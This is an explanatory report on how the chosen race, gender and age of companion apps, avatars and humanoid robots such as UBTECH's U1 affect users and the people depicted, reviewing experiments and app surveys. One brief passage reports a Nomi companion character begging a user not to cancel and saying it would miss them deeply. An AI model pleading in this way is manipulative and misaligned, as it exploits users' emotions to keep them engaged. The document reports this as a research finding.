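# Choosing the race, gender and age of AI avatars and humanoid robots: effects on users and the case for limits

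## Who chooses how a machine looks, and what can that choice affect?

Humanoid robots, AI companions (apps that play a friend or partner in a continuing conversation) and customer-service avatars (animated figures that answer customers on a screen) usually have a face, a voice and a name. People read a gender, an age and often a race or ethnicity into those features, although the machine has none of these. Many sellers let customers choose these features. Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments on how they change people's responses, first with talking computers and later with robots and chatbots. Whether sellers should limit the choice depends partly on who makes it and who it is made for.

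A person living alone might give the character in a companion app the look and voice of a young Black woman, and nobody else will ever talk to it. A hotel manager might choose a similar face and voice for a receptionist robot at the front desk, where every guest who wants a room key has to deal with it.

In both cases, the company that makes or sells the machine (the provider) decides which appearances to offer, a buyer picks one, and a user interacts with the machine. The companion's buyer is also its user and can change the character later. At the hotel, the manager is the buyer and the guests are the users, so a guest who dislikes the robot's appearance can do little except find another hotel.

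The choice can also affect the people whom the appearance depicts, in these examples young Black women, who take part in neither purchase. If the machine changes how others think of them, any harm falls on them even if they never encounter it. Occasionally the appearance depicts one identifiable person. *Appearance*, a handbook chapter on the design of artificial characters (McDonnell and Mutlu, 2021), describes an on-screen copy of a real doctor whose recommendations swayed participants' decisions much as the doctor's own did. "I chose it for myself" is a good answer to many worries about the companion's user, but the hotel manager cannot give it, and it does not address the effects on the people depicted.

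### From a face or a voice to a social category

A robot acquires a gender in two steps, according to *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022), a review of 35 papers that compared male and female versions of the same robot. Designers encode gender by adding gender cues, which are features that lead people to read a machine as male or female. Users decode it when they attribute a gender to the machine based on what they see and hear. Users can do this even when designers encoded no gender, as people have with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner.

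The cues in these experiments are often slight. Most teams changed the robot's voice, its name or both. Others changed the hairstyle, facial features, clothes, colour or body proportions, and one changed only the pronouns. Minimal cues also seem to be enough to suggest ethnicity. In early studies reported in *You Say Robots Have a Race, Ethnicity, or Gender?*, Barfield (2023) gave robots an accent, or an ethnic name and a stated place of origin such as China or Mexico, and found that people attributed an ethnic identity to them.

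The shape of a robot's body, including parts that an engineer may have added for mechanical reasons, also affects how people perceive it. For *The Shape of Our Bias* (2022), 153 people rated the humanoid robots in the ABOT research database. Legs and a torso made ratings more masculine, while eyelashes and clothing made them more feminine. Robots without facial features such as eyes seemed older. People saw most of the robots as young adults and as masculine or neutral.

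Providers have commercial reasons to add cues. McDonnell and Mutlu describe a common method, metaphorical design, in which the machine resembles something familiar so that users know at once what to expect of it. For example, people expect a robot that looks like a maid or a butler to be good at housework. Valerie, a receptionist robot, had a cubicle, a backstory and clothes to match. Leaving gender out may also be a disadvantage, since Reese (2023), in *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?*, reports a study in which people felt less attached to gender-neutral technology.

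But the provider controls only the cues. Users do not always read them as intended, and leaving them out does not guarantee that users will see the machine as neutral. In one experiment that Perugia and Lisy reviewed, participants rated a robot with no gender cue as more male than one designed to be male. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) note in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* that some listeners hear a female-voiced assistant as neutral or as something else. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) cites research in which people classified ambiguous voices as male or female.

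At least a dozen of the 35 papers did not check whether participants read the robot's gender as the researchers intended. When one of these papers reports that gender made no difference, that may be because participants never noticed it.

### Computers as social actors

The usual explanation for why people treat a machine according to its apparent race, gender or age is Computers Are Social Actors, a theory from the 1990s. According to this theory, people automatically apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other, even though they know they are dealing with a machine. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) claimed that everyone responds this way and that thinking about the response does not make it go away. They argued that because only living things behaved socially for nearly all of human history, the brain never evolved a separate way of reacting to a machine that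 offers praise.

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) applied the theory to gender with 40 participants and a computer whose only gender cue was its voice. Participants judged the female-voiced computer to know more about love and relationships, and the male-voiced one to know more about computers. Many later studies of robots and voice assistants build on this experiment.

The 1997 experiment's result has not replicated well. Jones and Zellou (2024), in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, rebuilt the experiment as an app with modern synthetic voices. Their 85 American students heard facts about the same two topics, one from a male voice and the other from a female voice, and then rated the tutor from 0 to 100. Voice gender had no effect on any rating or on how well the students remembered the facts. However, students who heard Spanish-accented voices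 rated the tutor as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than students who heard American voices did, although both groups remembered the facts similarly well. So a social bias did carry over to the machine, but it concerned accent, whereas the 1997 experiment had found a gender bias.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the theory's founding experiment, a 1994 study of politeness. A desktop computer taught each participant some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Half the participants then evaluated it on the same computer and half on an identical one in the next room. In 1994, participants gave higher ratings on the same machine (an average of 5.6) than on the other (4.5). Heyselaar followed the original scripts with 132 people and got an average of 5.7 in both conditions. She attributes the change to novelty, since a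 computer that behaved socially in any way was strange in the early 1990s and is not now. She also allows that today's participants may have assumed all computers share data and so been polite on both.

Researchers disagree about how widely the theory applies. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) considers its core assumption still valid, except perhaps for desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects it to apply to chatbots, because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. That seems reasonable for now, since Heyselaar's computer deliberately had no face, voice or name. But if she is right about novelty, a hotel guest meeting a robot for the first time is more likely to show the effect than someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) gives another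 reason for caution about companions, which is that the classic experiments were mostly single sessions with a computer that followed fixed rules, while today's chatbots adapt to the user over time.

### Warmth and competence

People judge a person or group mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth is about intentions, such as whether someone helps, cooperates or puts others first, while competence is about ability. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) summarises research in which people saw members of their own group as warmer than outsiders even when both behaved identically. This is one reason to expect that a machine's apparent race or gender might matter differently to different users.

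According to the stereotype content model, the standard account in social psychology, people admire groups that seem both warm and competent, pity those that seem warm but incompetent, and envy those that seem competent but cold. A stereotype can therefore sound kind and still do harm, as when people find someone sweet but wouldn't trust them to manage the accounts.

People judge machines in similarly mixed ways. In *Models of (Often) Ambivalent Robot Stereotypes* (Perugia, Boor and colleagues, 2023), 120 people rated 80 robots on communion and agency, which are closely related to warmth and competence. Robots with childlike features such as cartoonish eyes scored higher on communion and lower on agency, and people thought them less suited to performing tasks. A hotel robot designed to seem friendly may therefore seem less able to help a guest with a billing problem. *Agent-Related Perceptions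 of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier customer service studies, treats warmth, competence and humanlikeness as the perceptions that shape customers' later responses. In experiments with a physical robot, warmth and competence were the strongest predictors of whether people wanted to interact with it again (*Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, 2020).

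### What researchers measure

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on the machine. Most studies measure it with a questionnaire, but behaviour can reveal it too. McDonnell and Mutlu describe an experiment that compared advice from an avatar, a humanoid robot and a real person. Participants were less likely to take the avatar's advice, whether or not the avatar was the expert.

Compliance means doing what the machine asks, and researchers can count how often people do it. In a 2009 experiment by Siegel and colleagues, a robot with a male or female voice explained its hardware to visitors and then asked them for a donation. Two later teams used the same experimental design with other robots. Compliance does not require trust. A hotel guest may reluctantly type a passport number into a robot receptionist because they need the room.

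Stereotyping here means applying a belief about a social group to a machine that resembles that group. Researchers often test for this by showing people two versions of the same robot and asking how suitable each would be for jobs traditionally associated with men or women. Grassini and Guidi (2026), for example, used task-suitability ratings to study the combined effect of a robot's body and apparent personality.

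Spillover occurs when dealing with a machine changes how users think of or treat real people. This outcome matters most to the people depicted and is the hardest to establish. Even heavily biased ratings of a robot cannot establish it, because participants may already have had the bias. Researchers have to measure responses to people, such as how participants judge job applicants afterwards, and compare them with those of participants who dealt with a different-looking machine or none. To show that a change lasts, they would need to measure again weeks later.

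### Reading an effect size

An effect size states how large a difference is, which is a separate matter from whether it is statistically significant (unlikely to be a product of chance). Suppose 100 guests rate a robot with an older face for competence and another 100 rate the same robot with a younger face, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages are 64 and 60. Individual ratings vary a good deal, with a standard deviation of 20, which is roughly how far a typical guest's rating lies from the group's average. The most common effect size, Cohen's d, divides the difference between the averages by that spread:

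d = (64 − 60) / 20 = 0.2

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If one guest is picked at random from each group, the guest who saw the older face will have given the higher rating about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. A hotel chain with a million guests a year might notice that difference, though no single guest would.

Small effects are also easy to miss. Heyselaar calculated that a study needs 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect. For a d of 0.2, the same calculation gives about 390 per group, so the imaginary hotel study, with 100, would probably find no significant difference. The papers that Perugia and Lisy reviewed had about 110 participants on average. Very small studies can also exaggerate effects, because only a very large difference can reach significance in them. The 1994 politeness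 experiment had about ten people per group, and its published statistics imply a d of roughly 1.6, while Heyselaar's replication found a d of −0.03.

Some studies report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.1, and a d of 0.5 to an r of about 0.24.

### Pictures, choices and behaviour

The easiest way to study appearance is to show people a picture and ask for a rating. They have little besides appearance to judge by, may guess what the researcher is after, and face no consequences for careless answers. Their ratings are good evidence that people associate a look with a trait, but weak evidence of how they would behave toward a machine with that look at a hotel desk.

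Asking people to choose between pictures is closer to how a buyer chooses from a menu, but it doesn't show how strong their preference is. If 70 people in 100 pick one face, they may care a great deal or hardly at all, and they might all have preferred a face that was not on offer.

For physical robots, the most direct evidence is how people behave toward one. They can hear the robot and stand next to it, and they also notice how useful or clumsy it is, which leaves less attention for its looks. These studies are expensive, so they tend to be small and to use one model of robot in one laboratory. A study that shows pictures of robots to a thousand people may detect a small difference that a study of forty people with a real robot would miss.

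Researchers disagree about how much is lost by using a screen. McDonnell and Mutlu cite a count of 65 studies comparing physical with virtual machines, in which 78.5% found the physical version better on at least one type of measure, which is a generous standard. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, instead pooled effect sizes from 34 studies and found no significant difference in how humanlike or socially present the robot seemed, or in how engaged people were. But their estimate for engagement was imprecise (r = −0.19, with a plausible range from −0.41 to 0.04), and an r of −0.41 would be a large effect. They did not test trust or compliance, and they cite an earlier meta-analysis in which physical robots did better on objective measures such as observed behaviour but not on questionnaires. All of this work compares one medium with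 another, so it does not show whether people who prefer, say, a lighter-skinned robot in a picture would still prefer it in person.

Studies that use a physical robot don't always measure behaviour. In about two thirds of the papers in Perugia and Lisy's review, participants saw a real robot in person, but many of them only watched it perform or listened to it talk, and then filled in a questionnaire. The donation experiments did measure behaviour, because visitors listened to the robot and then decided whether to give it any money.

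## What looks do sellers offer, and how do they market them?

Far more people choose the appearance of a character in a phone app than that of a humanoid robot. Manufacturers shipped about 18,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, and fewer than 0.8% of them, or under 150, went to private homes, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Cheng's *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home*. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 16 companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. In June 2026, the Chinese robot maker UBTECH began taking orders for the U1, a home companion robot with silicone skin and a human face. Its buyers now have some of the choices that app users have had for years.

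### The U1: one man, one woman and a choice of styling

The U1 comes in a male version (183 cm, 42 kg) and a female version (168 cm, 35.2 kg). Both run for two to four hours on a charge, and neither does housework. Gasgoo's *Starting from 119,800 yuan, UBTECH UWORLD U1 full-channel orders exceed 10,000* (2026) lists the U1 Lite, which has only half a torso, at 119,800 yuan (about $17,650) and the full-body U1 Pro at 169,800 yuan. For the top model, the U1 Ultra, buyers pay 880,000 yuan if they choose the female robot and 990,000 yuan if they choose the male one. The 12.5% difference may reflect the cost of building a larger body as well as what buyers will pay.

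UBTECH revealed the robots' looks before it announced prices. Early footage showed a man with sharp features and a woman with long golden hair, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Ultra-bionic Humanoid Robot Pre-orders Surpass 2,110 Units* (2026). The range was wider at the launch on 30 June, where the news site TechNode reported more than 50 models with different body types, between 1.60 and 1.85 metres tall. 杜 (2026), a Shenzhen newspaper reporter, wrote in *能做心理疗愈 颜值帅气大方 优必选超仿生人形机器人订单破万* that more than 20 were on display.

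UBTECH's customers could change much less of the robot's appearance than the company advertised. Its advertising said buyers could customise the robot's looks as they pleased, according to *最高99万！优必选机器人卖爆，但实机有落差* (2026), from the financial news outlet 雷达财经. But when 顾 (2026), a Hangzhou newspaper reporter, asked UBTECH's shop on the retail site JD.com about custom faces, customer service replied that buyers could change only the hairstyle, clothes and make-up (*1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”*). The robot's structure and the moulds for making it ruled out other changes in the short term.

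That answer also seems to rule out a choice of skin tone. Humanoid.Guide's *U1 Pro*, an entry in an online robot catalogue, lists skin tone among the options, but the catalogue marks the entry "Not Verified", and UBTECH did not mention skin tone in its launch release. The shop's answer is more reliable because the shop was taking the orders. If the shop was right, UBTECH decides the robot's face and apparent ethnicity, and the buyer chooses its gender and clothes.

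UBTECH (2026) reported 13,361 orders by launch day, compared with 1,079 full-size humanoids sold in all of 2025. These orders were reservations with a refundable 3,000-yuan deposit, and the shop began taking them four weeks before it announced final prices. One person in Hangzhou, who had paid the deposit after watching the "too lifelike" promotional videos, had second thoughts on seeing the price (谢, 2026, *优必选超仿生机器人亮相，预售订单破万台*). The order count therefore shows strong curiosity about the U1, but not how many people will buy one.

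It is also unclear how many robots UBTECH delivered on time, because the company gave no figure for units shipped. It had promised the first batch by mid-September. On 28 September it told the business reporter 杨 that deliveries had begun and that it was filling orders in sequence (*独家|仿生机器人交付延期*, 2026). The same day, customer service at its JD.com shop said that the robot was still on pre-sale and that none had shipped. Both statements could be true if the first robots went to customers who had ordered elsewhere. UBTECH also denied a report that it had delayed the U1 Pro to 30 November.

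### Adults only, with exceptions

Staff at the launch told Chang (2026) that UBTECH sells the U1 only to adults (*UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*). The pre-sale terms also restrict use to adults, according to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*机器人伴侣来了！10天预售3800台 搭载养成系情感大模型*, 2026). But the company plans to give robots away every year, and in its release it lists children growing up apart from one or both parents among the people it wants to help, without explaining how the donations fit with the age limit.

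UBTECH plans to donate 100 robots with custom faces in 2026, using 3D facial reconstruction and a cloned voice to recreate "designated individuals". Cheng lists the recipients as older people whose children have left home, families who have lost an only child, and families of people whom the state recognises as martyrs. Many of these robots will therefore probably look like a dead or absent relative.

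UBTECH says it can make a face to order, at least in small numbers, but it tells paying customers in its shop that it cannot. If the shop starts offering custom faces, some buyers will probably ask for a celebrity's. Chen Songqing, the founder of a Guangzhou technology company, told 每日经济新闻 that the harder cases would be faces that resemble a real person without copying them exactly. He advised makers to check each request beforehand and to accept only original characters or the buyer's own likeness.

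### The same robot in a car showroom

Businesses are buying the U1 too. In November 2026 Yongda, a Chinese chain of luxury car dealerships, ordered 400 of the Pro version for product demonstrations, promotion and customer service, according to ChinaTechNews' *UBTECH Seals Deal to Supply 400 Bionic Humanoid Robots* (2026). UBTECH agreed to deliver them by the end of the year. The two companies also plan to adapt the software for car retailers and build a network to sell and lease the robots.

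Like the hotel guests in the previous section, Yongda's car shoppers are greeted by a face that someone else chose. The buyer and the user would often be different people in other uses that UBTECH lists, including reception work, elder care and psychological support.

The robot's looks were not obviously designed for this work. 顾 describes the male version as a domineering boss and the female one as a film star, and doubts that anyone who saw them would think first of reception desks or care for the elderly. Such a face may well appeal to a buyer who wants a companion, but it might not appeal to an 85-year-old in a care home, and the shop offers no plainer or older one. Every version it sells also looks either male or female, so any business that buys a U1 has to choose a gender.

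### How much choice do app menus give?

Apps are less bound by moulds, so their makers can offer as many faces as they like. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) is the broadest survey so far. It searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend", and identified 489 apps that advertised a lasting character, free-form conversation and generative AI. In December one researcher worked through 30 of them: the ten with the most reviews, ten drawn at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from the remainder.

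Of the 30 apps, 22 had photorealistic people and 23 had cartoon characters, mostly in the style of Japanese anime. Only four had simpler humanoid figures. Many apps offered more than one style.

On 16 of the apps, users could create characters and publish them for others to talk to. Most of these apps let users describe a character in their own words, so the companies have no complete list of the looks on offer. The companies influence how these characters look mainly through their rules and their choice of which characters to promote.

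Another 13 apps focused on one companion or a small group. Ten of them typically limited users to picking a name or choosing characteristics from a fixed list. A company that writes such a list decides which bodies and skin tones its app offers.

Seven of the 30 apps asked which gender the user wanted to talk to. Some also accepted photographs, so users could model a character on a real person without asking them. For ethical reasons, Brigham and colleagues did not test this. They did see one safeguard in Character AI, one of the most popular apps, whose video tool flagged their computer-generated character as looking like a photograph of a real person and offered to restyle it.

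### Five popular apps in detail

Rauh and colleagues examined fewer apps more closely. They listed over 130 from an earlier market survey and searches of Google's app store in Ireland and the UK. They narrowed the list to apps that simulate relationships and allow a good deal of customisation, then chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

One researcher followed a script on a freshly reset phone and made three screen recordings, one while signing up and creating a character, one while using the free features, and one after paying for a subscription. The whole team annotated the first recording. Two researchers separately annotated the other two recordings for each app, then compared notes. The researchers used a form to note whether a character's appearance, default settings or output reinforced a stereotype, and whether the user could change the settings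 to avoid it.

The team recorded 55 occurrences of stereotyping or erotica and disagreed about only three. Most of the 55 were erotic or objectifying content (32), and the other 23 were stereotypes. Of those stereotypes, 17 concerned the characters and six were assumptions about the user.

| App | How users set a character's appearance | Stereotypes | Erotic or objectifying content |
|---|---|---|---|
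| Linky | Few settings, but a large marketplace of ready-made characters | 9 | 24 |
| Paradot | Detailed profile with age, voice and appearance; shop for face, hair and clothes | 9 | 4 |
| Nomi | Descriptions in the user's own words | 2 | 2 |
| Replika | One animated figure with many settings; shop for clothes and looks | 2 | 0 |
| HiWaifu | Few settings; mostly anime characters | 1 | 2 |

In Paradot, every white skin tone cost more than any other skin tone. Rauh and colleagues say this perpetuates racism and results from the drive to make money. Paradot may have charged more for what sold best, but the higher price still presents white skin as the premium version. The pricing also makes it harder to infer users' preferences from their choices, since someone who picks a darker character may like the look or may be saving money.

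The team also found that Paradot's options were "normative and non-diverse", with few or no body types outside conventional standards of beauty. Linky assumed heterosexual relationships by default and described one skin colour as "yellow", apparently meaning Asian.

Most of the erotic content was in Linky, which is more a catalogue of characters, usually highly sexualised women, than a tool for designing a companion. One image showed a woman in revealing clothes struggling to lift heavy objects. Of the 20 public reviews of Linky that best matched the researchers' description of stereotyping and erotica, nine were complaints about such content and three were favourable to it.

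These counts do not measure how common such material is across each app. The researcher signed up to Linky as a man who wanted to talk to women, and a woman looking for a boyfriend might have seen something different. Some of the sexual content, however, appeared before the app asked about gender. Annotators also have more to count in an app with a huge catalogue than in one with a single character, which may partly explain why they counted nine stereotypes in Linky and two in Replika. The finding about skin prices does not depend on counting, and anyone with the app could check it.

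### What sellers promise

Sellers mainly promise a companion who never tires of the user. 谢 reports that UBTECH's founder, Zhou Jian, said the U1 won't call its owner annoying and will join in whatever the owner wants to play. Characters on some apps go further. When Rauh and colleagues told a Nomi character that they were cancelling the subscription and deleting the app, it begged them to stay and said it would miss them deeply. Linky has a category of characters called "yandere", an anime term for obsessively possessive lovers.

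Bai Huiren, who teaches philosophy at Zhejiang University, told 顾 that people who form close relationships with such robots could come to see obedience as the ideal in a partner and lose the ability to deal with disagreement. Bai was predicting the effects of the U1, which had not yet reached any customers.

Sellers also promise a close match between product and user. UBTECH claims that the U1's personality develops to suit its owner and that its software recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy. Apps ask questions to try to find a match. Replika begins with a long survey about what the user wants and about their mental health. BALA AI, one of the apps Brigham and colleagues tested, lets users tick interests such as "secret affair" and "domination", and Emochi offers roles including "Schoolmate" and "Boss".

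A product may not look like its advertisement. After watching the launch by video, 顾 found the U1's expressions stiff, and 雷达财经 reports that some people who had seen the robot in person complained that it was less attractive than in the promotional videos. Rauh and colleagues found that the character pictures they generated in the apps were worse than the ones the apps displayed to attract users. Experiments that show people polished images of a robot or avatar may therefore overstate the appeal of the actual product.

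### Girlfriends, boyfriends and a man in a suit

The names of companion apps suggest that their makers mostly have men in mind. Eight of the 30 apps in the Brigham sample had a gendered name. Seven referred to a woman, such as EVA AI Girlfriend and Virtual Girl, and one to a man, My Virtual Boyfriend. The researchers searched for both "boyfriend" and "girlfriend", so the search terms don't explain the imbalance, but eight names are too few to estimate the ratio across the market reliably. An app with a gendered name may still be marketed to both sexes. HiWaifu is named after fans' word for a beloved female anime character, but its store description offers a "Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend".

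Some of the interest in the U1 in China comes from players of otome games, romance games made for women. One fan told 每日经济新闻 that a robot version of a hero from the otome game *Love and Deepspace* would sell out if it cost around 100,000 yuan. She wanted a particular face, so a choice of hairstyles would not satisfy her. The Hangzhou customer who hesitated over the price also played otome games. UBTECH said it had begun working with the owners of existing characters, which would be one way to reach such buyers.

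UBTECH sells the U1 in male and female versions, and the order total it announced combines them. The industry observers 每日经济新闻 interviewed expected the buyers to be single young people living alone, or people aged 35 to 50 with money to spend, and did not single out women. It would therefore be an exaggeration to call the U1 a boyfriend product and contrast it with a Western market for girlfriend products.

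UBTECH presents its male and female robots differently. In its most popular video, the male robot wears a fitted suit and gold-rimmed glasses, while the female robot is having eyeshadow and blusher applied. Press coverage also described them differently. 杜 called the male robots coldly handsome and praised the female ones for delicate features and skin like cream. The male robot's costume suggests money and authority, and the female robot's scene is entirely about her looks, although the two robots have the same software and number of joints.

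## What looks do people choose, and does choosing raise trust?

A seller's figures reflect its prices, default settings and advertising as well as its customers' preferences. Researchers can remove those influences by offering every option on equal terms. *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026) reports two experiments that did this, in which 1,038 Americans chose robots for four workplaces.

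### Six colours and four workplaces

The first experiment had 421 participants, about a quarter each Asian, Black, Latino and White. They read about four workplaces (a construction site, a hospital, a home tutoring session and a sports field) and saw a picture of each with no people in it. For each workplace, they chose one of six robots that differed only in colour. Four were skin tones, which the researchers took from a database of photographed faces, and the other two, silver and teal, were neutral.

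The researchers also varied how humanlike the robots were, using five levels from a machine without limbs to one with a full human outline. Each participant saw robots from only one level.

| Workplace | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver | Teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction site | 8.8% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 19.0% | 23.0% | 29.5% |
| Hospital | 27.9% | 15.0% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 21.5% | 23.6% |
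| Home tutoring | 23.5% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 24.5% | 30.6% |
| Sports field | 8.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 24.5% | 24.2% |

People chose silver or teal about half the time, although these were only two of the six options. The hospital was the only workplace where people chose a skin tone (light) more often than either silver or teal.

People who did choose a skin tone chose differently depending on the robot's job. For the hospital, 51% of them chose light and 8% chose dark. For the construction site, 19% chose light and 40% chose dark. Choices for tutoring resembled those for the hospital, and choices for sport resembled those for construction.

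The sorting also differed between groups of participants, as their choices of light and dark robots for two of the workplaces show:

| Participants | Hospital: light | Hospital: dark | Construction: light | Construction: dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 37.9% | 1.9% | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Black | 21.0% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 31.8% |
| Latino | 35.8% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| White | 17.1% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 26.7% |

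A preference for robots of their own colour does not fully explain participants' choices. White participants were the least likely to choose a light robot for the hospital. Black participants chose dark robots for construction more often than any other group, but hardly ever for the hospital. With about 105 people in each group, gaps of less than ten percentage points may be due to chance, but several of these gaps are much wider.

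If people were reacting to the colours as skin, the sorting should be stronger for robots that look more human. He and colleagues predicted this, but their regression did not support it. They still argue that moderately humanlike robots provoke the most bias, citing a peak at the middle level of human-likeness, where about 42% of participants chose a light robot for the hospital. However, with 120 combinations of level, workplace and colour, a few would stand out by chance.

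### Where "nearly six times" comes from

In the second experiment, 617 other people made the same four choices, but each picture included a human worker. Two of the four workers fitted a common stereotype, such as a Latino construction worker or a White hospital worker, and two were less typical, such as a White construction worker or an Asian sports professional. The researchers had matched a skin tone to each worker's race, and they counted how often people chose it.

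In a regression, He and colleagues obtained an odds ratio of 5.93 comparing the stereotypical pictures with the less typical ones in their second experiment. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* wrongly presents this as a difference in rates between the two experiments, stating that people who had seen a worker chose a matching robot at nearly six times the rate of people in the first. The researchers invited the confusion by writing "5.93 times more likely."

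The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20 people in 100 choose a dark robot, the probability is 0.20, but the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The two are nearly equal for rare events, but the odds become much larger than the probability as events become more common.

The researchers' follow-up paper gives the raw percentages. People chose the matching colour 19.2% of the time after a stereotypical picture and 6.9% of the time after a less typical one:

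ratio of probabilities = 19.2 / 6.9 ≈ 2.8

ratio of odds = (19.2 / 80.8) / (6.9 / 93.1) ≈ 3.2

People were about 2.8 times as likely to choose the matching robot. The remaining difference between 3.2 and 5.93 comes from the regression, which adjusts for participants' other characteristics and lets the effect vary with how humanlike they found the robot.

Even 2.8 overstates the effect of the workers in the pictures, because people were already more likely to choose the colours that matched the stereotypical pictures. Those colours were brown for construction, light for the hospital, medium for tutoring and dark for sport. People in the first experiment, who saw no workers, chose them 17.3% of the time on average. They chose the colours that matched the less typical workers only 7 or 8% of the time (the two papers describe slightly different pairings).

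Most of the gap therefore existed before anyone saw a worker. Adding pictures of stereotypical workers seems to have raised matching choices from about 17% to 19% on average across the four workplaces. The researchers report stronger shifts for tutoring and sport, where the pictures may have had more effect. The first experiment's evidence of sorting is stronger than the second's evidence that people copy what they have just seen.

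### The reasons people gave

Participants also explained each choice in writing. In a follow-up paper, *Why That Robot?*, He, Zhang and Barfield (2026) sorted 4,146 of these explanations into categories. They drew up the categories by hand and had Google's Gemini model apply them. Gemini agreed with the human coders' final decision on 83 of 100 test explanations.

Most of the explanations (52%) were about whether the robot suited the job, and 22% were about feelings, such as finding the robot friendly or calming. In 14.5%, people stated a personal taste or said they had chosen at random. In 10%, they stressed that the robot was a machine, sometimes adding that it should not have a human skin tone. Only 48 explanations (1.2%) referred to a stereotype or to the participant's own identity.

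People gave functional reasons more often for brown and dark robots than for silver and teal ones. One person who picked a dark robot for the construction site wrote that the colour "will show less dirt". People who picked light robots for the hospital often described them as clean or sterile.

The follow-up also compared the reasons people gave for choosing a robot close to their own skin tone. Asian participants who chose medium robots gave feelings as the reason 46% of the time, compared with 32 to 37% for other participants who chose the same colour. Black participants who chose dark robots gave functional reasons 75% of the time. He and colleagues conclude that choosing a robot that resembles oneself does not bring everyone the same emotional benefit. They suggest that American culture has stripped dark skin of its association with warmth, so people explain choosing a dark robot in terms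 of competence instead.

The workplaces could explain at least part of the difference. In the first experiment, about 85% of Black participants' choices of a dark robot were for construction or sport, the two workplaces where participants of every race mostly gave functional reasons. Black participants also gave functional reasons for 60% of all their choices, more than any other group. The researchers would need to compare the groups within a single workplace to show that matching itself feels different. The evidence for White participants is also weak, because they gave feelings as the reason for 25% of their choices of a light robot, barely above the 22% average across all participants and robot colours.

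### Dirt, hygiene and hidden bias

He and colleagues suspect that many functional reasons are rationalisations for choices driven by stereotypes. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the match between the reasons and the choices, and did not measure motive directly.

The practical reasons could be sincere. The follow-up cites marketing research from 2020 in which people judged dark products to be more durable and light ones more user-friendly, though people don't think of products such as suitcases as having a race. Christoph Bartneck, who ran early experiments on whether people treat dark robots as they treat Black people, told Scientific American that "nobody cares about the color of your washing machine". Anyone who wanted a dark robot for a dirty site also had little alternative to brown, because neither neutral colour on the menu was dark. And the sorting was no stronger for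 the more humanlike robots, on which brown looks most like skin.

But dirt and hygiene cannot explain most of these choices, because few people mentioned them. Cleanliness was the main reason in only 6.8% of the hospital explanations, far below the share of people who chose a light robot there. Participants also preferred light robots to dark ones for home tutoring, which is not dirty work.

Some participants also seem to have come up with practical reasons after choosing a colour. On the construction site, people who picked a light robot after seeing a White worker called it strong and durable, while people who picked a brown one after seeing a Latino worker said it would hide dirt. A few participants stated the stereotype outright, including one who explained choosing a dark sports robot by saying that most athletes are Black.

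Both accounts can be true of the same person. Someone may sincerely believe that dark surfaces hide dirt and still find that argument more persuasive for a construction site than for a muddy sports field or a hospital laundry. An experiment could separate the two accounts by adding robots in pale and dark versions of a colour that no human skin has, such as blue. If people sent the dark blue robots to the construction site as readily as the dark brown ones, an association with colour would be enough to explain the choice. If skin tone affected their choices more than the shade of blue did, that would point to race.

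All of this evidence comes from Americans looking at drawings. Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist who observes people interacting with real robots in Europe and Asia, told Scientific American that race had not emerged as a significant factor in his fieldwork. He doubts that findings from online pictures will carry over to physical robots or to other countries. However, he studies how people treat a robot already in place, and buyers often choose from pictures.

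### An illustration: 10,000 hospital orders

The motive matters for judging the buyer, but it makes no difference to which robots end up in which jobs. Suppose that hospitals order 10,000 robots, one at a time, and that each buyer chooses as the average participant in the first experiment did. (This is an illustration. Nobody has yet sold robots on this scale from such a menu.) The hospitals would receive:

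| Colour | Robots |
|---|---|
| Light | 2,790 |
| Teal | 2,360 |
| Silver | 2,150 |
| Medium | 1,500 |
| Brown | 760 |
| Dark | 430 |

The total is ten short of 10,000 because the published percentages are rounded. Hospitals would have more than six light robots for every dark one. If construction firms also ordered 10,000 robots and chose as participants did for the construction site, they would receive 880 light robots and 1,900 dark ones. Across both industries, about three quarters of the light robots would work in hospitals and about four fifths of the dark ones on construction sites.

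Most buyers in this example did not choose a light robot for the hospital, and nearly half chose silver or teal. A hospital manager who ordered one light robot could give a good reason for it. Only someone who can see all the orders, usually the provider, can see the pattern.

The ratio of light to dark robots depends heavily on the race of the buyers. If all 10,000 hospital buyers chose as the White participants did, they would choose 1,710 light robots and 860 dark ones, about two to one. If they chose as the Asian participants did, they would choose 3,790 light robots and 190 dark ones, about twenty to one. The averages in the example weight the four groups equally, as the experiment did, but real purchasing managers will not be evenly split among those groups.

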